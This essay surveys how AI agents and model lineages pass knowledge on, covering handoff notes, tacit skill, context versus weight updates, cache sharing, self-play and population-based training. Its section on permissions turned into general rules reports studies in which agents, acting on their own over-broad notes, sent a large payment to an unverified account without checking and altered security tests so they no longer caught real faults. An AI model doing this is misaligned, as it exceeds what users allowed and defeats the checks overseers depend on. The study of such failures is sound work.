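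The notes fail mainly because their writers haven't found the rules yet. When a fact was right in one of Sol's notes, it was still right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In worlds that the lone Sol agent solved within two lives, the chain lost only 0.03 marks. In worlds that the lone agent took more than four lives to solve, or never solved, the chain lost 1.01. Better instructions to the writer hardly helped. On its ten worst worlds, Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 1.98 when it had to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody can explain yet.

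An agent that has found the library fault can easily describe it to a successor. But suppose three agents with less time each see one failure, in files of 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 records. If each writes only that large files sometimes lose data, no successor will notice that all three numbers are multiples of 500, the batch size. Keeping the raw logs would preserve the record counts.

Liu recommends storing the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This works for a handful of sessions, but five debugging sessions of 200,000 tokens each would fill a million-token context. A record of three thousand agents' work would therefore need a search system to pick out the relevant parts.

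Repeated rewriting doesn't always do so much damage. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 update a text memory every night for ten simulated days, using the old memory and that day's conversations. It could then answer 76% of questions about what users had told it, compared with 14% when the memory held only the latest messages. Recall was no worse for older facts than for newer ones. But this memory grew to 117,000 tokens, and most of the answers were facts users had stated outright. The memory also preserved mistakes. After Zou altered 40% of the messages, mostly by inserting plausible errors, recall fell to 60%, and a wrong detail often displaced a correct one from another message.

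### Chains of people

Liu based the experiment on one with people, reported in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021). Eighty participants formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit. Their bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

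The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. In most games, the chains reached the same level as individuals playing alone with unlimited lives, after roughly the same number of lives. Some players did badly, but the next player still received the message and often recovered.

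The human chains lost little or nothing, while all six models lost something, but this doesn't show that people write better notes. Tessler and colleagues' participants had two lives, so they could test a guess before writing it down, and their successors played the same levels, which made a description of the route useful. The participants' notes also had no 300-character limit. The people who played alone came from a separate study and may have taken more risks because they had unlimited lives. Nobody has tested people on Liu's worlds.

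### What artificial worlds leave out

Liu selected worlds that an uninformed agent fails and an informed one solves, so success depends almost entirely on knowing the rules. Real work often depends less on such knowledge, because a software project also has code, tests and documentation. In *Handoff Debt*, agents that took over with only the code still solved 34% to 46% of their tasks. Notes for real work are also longer, and those in *Handoff Debt* added about 2,600 characters to the typical prompt, nearly nine times Liu's limit.

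Liu claims only that the causes of the loss rank in the same order for the models tested, not that the size of the loss carries over to real work. Even that ranking is doubtful for Terra, since compressing once caused a slightly larger loss than compressing repeatedly. The code isn't public, which makes the results harder to check. Real projects could also be worse than these worlds in some ways, because their rules change and nobody has a complete list of them.

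### Permissions that become general rules

A true note can still do harm if its writer leaves out when it applies. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. A typical note read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

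The researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with much more serious tasks, where a careful agent would find a reason to check with the user. In one, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without the note, the agent raised the problem in all ten trials. With it, the agent applied the configuration in all ten. The table shows how often five Claude models acted without asking in 100 such scenarios from everyday life:

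| Model | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Models differed greatly. Newer ones did better here, but not on every test. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated tests and wrote notes on how to do it. They then met correct tests that had caught real faults in security checks and other safeguards. The agents sometimes altered these tests so that they no longer caught the faults. Sonnet 5 did so in 82% of cases with its notes and 3% without them, Opus 4.8 in 41% and 5%, and Fable 5 in 5% and none. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so in 96% of cases with its notes and 36% without them, even though its notes were narrower than the Claude models'.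 Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% of theirs.

These scenarios were designed to provoke the problem, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, and having agents ask before they rely on a remembered preference for anything irreversible. Better wording alone may not be enough, since agents also acted unsafely on notes that looked narrow. Providing the full record doesn't completely solve the problem either, because several models took the permission too far even when they could read the original conversation. All these notes went back to an agent working for the same user, but in a shared instruction file, one person's "no need to check with me" could reach the agents of everyone on the project.

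## Knowledge in weights that cannot be written down

A note can pass on only what its writer can put into words, and people often can't put their own skills into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. Tacit knowledge is skill like this, which its holder can use but cannot describe fully enough for a reader to learn it. Polanyi thought that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to something else, and that focusing on the particulars destroys their meaning. For example, a pianist who starts thinking about individual fingers may lose the tune.

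The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had earlier distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued that skilful action can't always depend on first consulting a correct rule, because choosing the right rule and applying it well also take skill, which would require a further rule, and so on without end. He concluded that knowing-how is "logically prior" to knowing-that, a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in its *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*. If Ryle was right, the reader of any note must already have some skill that did not come from a note.

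### The saxophone argument

Dwarkesh Patel applies this to AI in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He imagines an endless series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each reads the notes left by earlier students, tries the instrument once and adds to the notes. Patel argues that no text they could write would let the next student play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to accumulate in a brain. He expects the same of many skills that AIs will need at work.

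Text can fail to pass on a skill for three reasons. The holder may not know what it is doing right, like the cyclist in Polanyi's example. A full description of the skill may be too long to use. Or the reader may understand every sentence and still be unable to do what it describes.

The saxophone example mainly shows the last of these. Even with a perfect manual by a master, a beginner's lips and fingers would need practice. But nobody in the line plays long enough to become good, so their written notes would be poor anyway. Similarly, most of the loss in the relay experiment arose because the writers hadn't yet found the rules.

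The accumulated length of written lessons is a separate problem. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that if an agent adds a lesson after every task and rereads all its lessons for each new one, the total reading grows with the square of the number of tasks. If each lesson is 100 tokens, then after 1,000 tasks the agent would be reading 100,000 tokens per task and would have read a total of about 50 million. Searching for only the relevant lessons avoids this if the search works.

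Unlike the students, an AI instance with frozen weights holds everything it learns in its context, so an identical copy that loads the complete context will compute the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences. The copy can then do whatever the first instance could, including things the first instance couldn't have explained. Tacit knowledge is therefore lost between such copies only when somebody shortens the context. Knowledge that training has put into the weights is harder to pass to a different model or to a person.

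### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and can't explain its moves in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in the network that people lack, then tried to teach it to them.

The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the continuation it chose, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of a worse one. They searched for a v with few non-zero entries for which v · z⁺ₜ was higher than v · z⁻ₜ at every step. They then collected other positions where the same v separated good play from bad.

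To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero on example positions and tested it on new ones. To ensure the checkpoint had not already learned the concept, they required it to agree with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves before this training. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a check against human games removed 27.1% of the rest. For the concepts that remained, the checkpoint learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of examples as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training.

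Four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to that square. It later gave up its queen, a sacrifice that works only because the pawn has moved.

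Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to look for odd moves in general. They also warn that their descriptions of the concepts may miss part of what AlphaZero does. Research on another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, gives some reason to expect this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in that network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper ones.

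Still, chess positions and moves can be written as text. A file of worked examples passed on part of a skill that neither AlphaZero nor the researchers could fully describe. This worked because the readers were already experts and could practise on the examples. A beginner would probably have learned very little from it.

### Proofs and the skill of finding them

Text can carry some knowledge completely. One example is a proof written in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. Any instance that receives the file can run the checker and use the theorem without trusting whoever wrote the proof or even understanding the argument.

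The file doesn't record how the author found the proof, including which approaches failed and why one intermediate result looked more worth proving than many others. A model gets better at such choices by training on many attempts, as a mathematician does by working on many problems. Similarly, a one-line note can give the workaround for the library fault but can't convey the skill of finding such faults.

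### Learning from context and learning in weights

If all of an agent's experience fits into its context, a fine-tuned copy has no information that the frozen model lacks. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves that any advantage of fine-tuning then measures how poorly the frozen model uses what it has read. Experiments can therefore test whether models, like the saxophone students, fail to turn what they read into skill.

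Putting facts in a model's context often works better than fine-tuning the model on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave an invented celebrity's name and then a description. When given the description, the model almost never picked the right name, but it was almost always right when the same sentences were in its context instead. Fine-tuning did about as well once the researchers had a model work out such inferences in context and added them to the training data.

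Fine-tuning can teach a model a narrow pattern better than in-context learning does. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammars. Fine-tuning was better on new strings of the kind the models had trained on, and the two methods were equally good on other kinds.

The closest test of Patel's claim comes from Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a Qwen model with 9 billion weights 109 tasks in four environments. The model could keep records of its past attempts in context, train an adapter on them with GRPO, or do both. Only its first attempts at each new task counted, so a gain meant that earlier tasks had taught it something. These are the success rates, using the rule for keeping records that worked best overall:

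| Environment | Neither | GRPO | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a Python library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context gave more than twice the gain of weight updates. SDPO, the self-distillation method, slightly lowered the average when used alone (27.1%).

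But the two channels taught different things. When the model could read old attempts, it spent less time looking up how the environment worked, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted queries without running them first. In one attempt at another task, it had to split a $119 bill equally among four people and asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75. Adding GRPO brought back much of the checking while lookups stayed low. Facts about an environment seem to pass well through context, whereas a habit such as checking one's work benefits from training.

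An earlier result fits this pattern. Fallah and colleagues tested whether a model would keep to its rules under pressure, and found that training helped greatly and examples in context didn't. The model had the rules in either case, but training helped it build the habit of sticking to them. However, the context held at most 20,000 tokens of past feedback, which may have put the in-context method at a disadvantage.

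Mirtaheri and colleagues used raw records, which are much longer than notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead tested written instructions, on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights that learned tool use, finance and biology in turn. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes. It raised finance accuracy by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. Knowledge stored as text can therefore be lost too, but here a developer can easily prevent the loss by saving the finance instructions and loading them for finance questions. Self-distillation fine-tuning was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

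These experiments all cover far less experience than a job would provide. The longest series in the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues was the database series, with 44 tasks, and GRPO did slightly better than context on it. Weight updates might well do better over thousands of tasks, when the records no longer fit in context.

### Sharing caches and activations

Instances can also exchange their internal state without turning it into words. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. The layer derives keys and values from these activations, which let the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

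A cache is far larger than the text it is computed from. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, it takes about 229,000 bits per token, whereas 18 bits are enough to identify the token. But as with gradients, an identical copy of the model could compute the cache from the text, so receiving it only saves computation.

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested how one copy of this model can use another's state. The first copy read a passage, and the second read the same passage with the answer to a question blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of questions correctly on its own and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. When the researchers replaced its keys with the most similar ones it had produced on other texts, accuracy fell to zero. It did far better when it kept its own cache and could also read the first copy's. With a small trained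 adapter, it did as well as if it had read the full passage. Overwriting activations worked without training, but the researchers had to specify the layer and the position in the text.

All their attempts to share state between models from different families failed. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) explains that small differences between separately trained models add up from layer to layer. Translation is possible with extra training. In that paper, a set of Google's Gemma-2 models learned to use a common format for their caches. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes Cache-to-Cache, which needs a separately trained translator for each pair of models. It also describes DroidSpeak, which shares caches between fine-tuned versions of one base model and recomputes the most important layers.

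It isn't clear that this channel can carry more than words do. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which exchanging internal state matched text but never beat it.

### Adapters and learned prefixes

An adapter can carry skill that no text states. The common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. A learned prefix is smaller still. It is a set of cache entries that training adjusts directly, so the entries needn't correspond to any possible words.

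Once a developer has trained an adapter, every instance of the same base model can load it. This gets around the saxophone problem, because only one instance's worth of practice is needed. The company Engram trains adapters for individual teams on their documents and conversations. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders say that such a model can answer a question in 100 tokens that would take a leading general model 100,000, though they give no measurements. A commenter under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) points to a faster way to make adapters, Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network generates one from a document almost instantly.

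An agent can use both text and adapters. The agent in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) keeps written memories, turns them into question-and-answer pairs, and trains a small set of weights on those pairs as it works.

However, like other changes to the weights, an adapter generally fits only the model it was trained for, so a company that changes models has to train a new one. Engram's founders need access to the weights, so they find open models easiest to work with. If a skill is too complex for an adapter, the alternative is a complete set of weights for each customer, which is expensive to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once, and that one person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing power per request.

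### Will better notes be enough?

Some writers expect the problem to shrink without any of this. In a reply to Patel, the AI newsletter Interconnects argued that nobody yet gives models enough context about a person's work, and that memory features and connections to other software will soon supply it. *When Memories Get Good* adds that writing notes for oneself is hard because a model has to judge what a fresh instance won't already know. Developers could train this skill directly by having an instance finish a task and write notes, then rewarding it based on how well new instances perform with those notes on similar and unrelated tasks. The post doesn't report testing this.

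It does estimate how long the space for notes might last. If half of a million-token context is free for notes, and an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens about each, the space fills up in 50 days. By then there may be a newer model that has a longer context and can compress the old notes.

This reply is strongest when the knowledge is factual or the reader already has most of the skill. A clarinettist would learn much more from the saxophone notes than Patel's beginners would, and each new model starts with more skills than the last. The reply is weaker for ideas that are new to the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that context may only let a model recombine concepts it already has, while changes to the weights can form new ones.

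In the discussion of imitation learning, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes proposes testing this by training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't go beyond what is in the books, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, too few to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors in one pass. Writing out its reasoning wouldn't help, he argues, because its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

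Another commenter replied that the model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, and that the cache for these explanations could serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations. He said nobody had run the experiment.

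## Self-play and expert iteration within one line of models

AlphaZero learned things about chess that world champions didn't know, without human games or instruction. It did so through a lineage, a series of checkpoints in which each one trains from, or with the help of, the one before. A lineage can keep accumulating knowledge as long as each checkpoint can use extra computation to improve on its first guess, and the next checkpoint can learn from the result.

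### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber named this cycle expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The expert is a program that searches many moves ahead from one position. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without searching.

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. In each position, the expert uses the apprentice's guesses to direct its search, and finds a better move.
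3. A new apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice directs the next round of searches.

The third step is distillation, with the current network plus search as the teacher. Search is slow and covers only one position at a time, but the network generalises to unsearched positions.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A network trained on a search program's moves, playing without looking ahead, won 87 of 162 games against that program. When the network guided the search, the program beat its original version in 97% of games. Doubling the search effort instead produced a win rate of only 56% against the original version.

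### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known use of the cycle is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's single network, which has two outputs. For each position, the network gives a probability pₐ for every move a and a forecast v of the result, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss.

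Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. At each step it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average forecast for that move so far and

U = k pₐ √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

with k a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves the network prefers, then turns to neglected ones. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, πₐ, which are usually much better than the network's own. When the game ends with result z, training reduces

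l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c|θ|²

Here (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts, the sum penalises differences from the search, and the last part keeps the weights θ small.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 95% and B 5%. The search finds that B wins and makes 1,400 of its 1,600 visits there. The sum in the formula is 2.63 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.38 if they matched the search's visit shares. After training, the next search starts with B and can concentrate on the moves that follow it.

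AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. The network did not learn everything the search could find. After a longer run, a larger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

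### Many players, one network

AlphaGo Zero also passed knowledge between copies of a network. Many copies of the current best network played games in parallel, while other machines trained a new network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. These machines saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, or about every six minutes. If a checkpoint won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network, it replaced all the copies that were generating games.

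The program played about 19 games a second. If a typical game lasted 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, about 1,500 games were in progress at any moment. A strong reply that one player found in a corner could reach all the others through the next accepted checkpoint.

On the same assumption about game length, training used each position only once or twice, so a single game would still barely change the weights. A good move spread because other players' searches found it too, and each small rise in its probability led those searches to try it sooner. Self-play recreates similar situations as often as necessary, whereas a fault in a software library appears only once in a session log.

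*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which dropped the test games and had all players load the latest weights. Self-play ran on 5,000 chips and training on 64 newer ones. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training.

Players need little bandwidth to report what they find, though they have to download each new checkpoint. Anthony and colleagues point out that the result of one search fits in less than a kilobyte, which is much smaller than a gradient.

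### STaR and verifiable rewards

A program can often check a language model's answer to a problem, so the model can learn from its own correct solutions without an opponent. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a collection with known answers, and the researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For the other questions, they showed the model the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the model on all the successful solutions and repeated the process.

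On multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a few worked examples in its context, 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. GPT-3, thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. Each round of STaR fine-tuned the original GPT-J, so only the text of the solutions passed from one round to the next.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) updates the same model continuously instead. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises the average reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual checks, which include correct answers, software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores, and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems trained this way. With GRPO, attempt i at a problem gets the score

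Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for all attempts at that problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores 2.6 and each failure scores −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Comparing failed and successful attempts also lets GRPO weed out bad steps that STaR would copy from a successful solution.

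A model can also set its own problems. For example, it can write a short program and ask what the program prints, and running the program gives the answer. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, works roughly like this. The problem-setter should be rewarded for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, since GRPO provides no training signal on problems the solver always or never gets right. Self-play in Go provides suitable difficulty automatically, because the opponent is always about equally strong and every game has a winner.

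### New abilities or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a language model anything new or only makes it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

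so a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both were given many attempts. With 128 attempts, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems than the trained version. On a hard competition, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain these results. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found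 valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Several papers support this view. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL mostly selected among reasoning patterns from pretraining, and observed no new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual recall and found that the trained models' advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mainly made stored facts easier to recall rather than adding new ones.

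But pass@k can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 43% of the time.

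Chen and colleagues then changed the training to concentrate on problems with few or no successes and to penalise failed attempts on them. This kept pass@256 at or above the original level on all four benchmarks. The gain was less than half a point on three of them and ten points, or three questions, on the fourth, a 30-question competition. The method clearly prevented losses, but there is little evidence that it produced new abilities.

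Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles with known rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within its output limit. The model failed the hardest 32 in all 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

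A Qwen model with 4 billion weights did something similar with logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 over-length problems within 16 attempts, whereas its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. In 7 of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. These problems were hard because of the output limit, so the starting version might have solved many of them step by step if allowed longer outputs. Still, the shortcuts were new procedures that the model could reuse.

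*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding partial progress raised the rate of one behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. This is weaker evidence that RL created a new behaviour than it sounds, because a behaviour that occurs 0.5% of the time has a 72% chance of appearing within 256 attempts. The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when the model was fine-tuned first, RL only made it more reliable.

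*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but rarely combines them, RL can teach the combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If it lacks a component skill, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every component reliably but still learned nothing from RL because they never combined the components in any attempt. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for RL to start working.

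Qu's account fits the evidence best. Standard RLVR mostly improves reliability, but it can also build new procedures out of old skills. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, so they can't show how much the largest models gain from much longer training.

### The need for a checker

A line of models without outside teachers depends on its method for judging which attempts were good. In Go, the rules determine this perfectly. For the library fault, a short test that counts the records would be enough. *SARL* (2026) describes the dependence on objective answers as a bottleneck, since many tasks have no such test.

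A checker that looks only at the result can also reward bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that a random guess would get right one time in five, and they warn that yes-or-no questions would let more poor explanations through. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that a reader can verify the written reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

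### Strategies that later checkpoints abandon

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured what a line of models loses as it improves. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every solution, so they could see which ones the model stopped finding.

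| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The untrained model did badly partly because it rarely wrote answers in the right format. Between steps 50 and 275, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose more than fivefold, but it produced only 31% of the solutions it had found earlier.

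Most of the lost skill was still in the weights. For openings that the final model rarely chose, it completed a valid solution 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the opening, for example "4 ×". The early checkpoint reached 11.3% with the same help. The model had become better at completing these solutions but now almost never started them. Blending some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing single-attempt accuracy.

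This narrowing is particularly harmful in a large population. In Henrich's model, progress depends on variation, and three thousand copies that all start with the same few ideas provide less of it. To preserve variation, developers can save old checkpoints or keep a league of past and rival players for the current one to play against.

### What other lineages can use

What one line of models learns doesn't automatically pass to models outside it. When DeepMind trained the larger AlphaGo Zero network, it started again from random play, and training took 40 days and 29 million games. It used the earlier network only to choose settings for the search. DeepMind likewise trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game.

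The records are easier to share than the weights. Silver and colleagues trained networks of four different designs on a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's solutions to chess puzzles. The equivalent for language models is a file of checked solutions, which another developer can use for distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger teacher, unlike RLVR, raised a model's score at every number of attempts they tested. A line of models can therefore pass on what it discovers on its own, but only if its developer saves and shares the solutions.

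## Archives and population-based training

AlphaGo Zero's players all used copies of one network. Other systems keep many competing solutions, and each searcher can build on what the others have found. Some copy whole networks between members of a population. Others store past solutions in an archive and build new ones from them. With an archive, a search can accumulate results even if the weights of the language model doing the searching never change.

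### Copying the strongest networks

Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, and a common way to find good ones is to start many runs with different settings and keep the best run. Those runs learn nothing from one another. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for passing what one run has learned to others.

1. Each member of a population trains its own network with its own settings.
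2. From time to time, the system ranks the members by score.
3. A member in the bottom 20% discards its network and copies the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training.

In an example from the paper, the score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), and two workers start with a and b both at 0.9. One worker can reduce only a and the other only b, so if they work alone, each gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. When the lower-scoring worker copies the other's values of a and b every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, the search reaches the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

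The method also worked on real tasks. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 40 agents on 15 levels of a three-dimensional game. The best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when the 40 agents trained separately. The gain was larger on four Atari games (from 147% to 181%) and smaller on StarCraft II exercises (from 36% to 39%). Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both.

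If one agent found something useful while exploring, its weights soon spread to others. Copying the weights passes on the discovery in full, whereas averaging thousands of copies would dilute it. However, the receiving agent loses everything it had learned itself.

Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and less reliable results. Between 20 and 40 members were enough for consistent gains, and adding more helped less and less, much as in Henrich's formula. Because the method is greedy, favouring whatever scores best now, all members of a small population may end up copying the same mediocre solution. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) adds that greedy choices can hurt performance later in training, whereas good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run.

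### Keeping the best solution of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that preserves variety. The user chooses a score and a few features that distinguish kinds of solutions. The features define a grid, and each cell holds the highest-scoring solution of its kind found so far.

1. Create some random solutions and put them in their cells.
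2. Pick a random solution from the grid and alter a copy of it.
3. Measure the new solution's score and features.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or holds something worse. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

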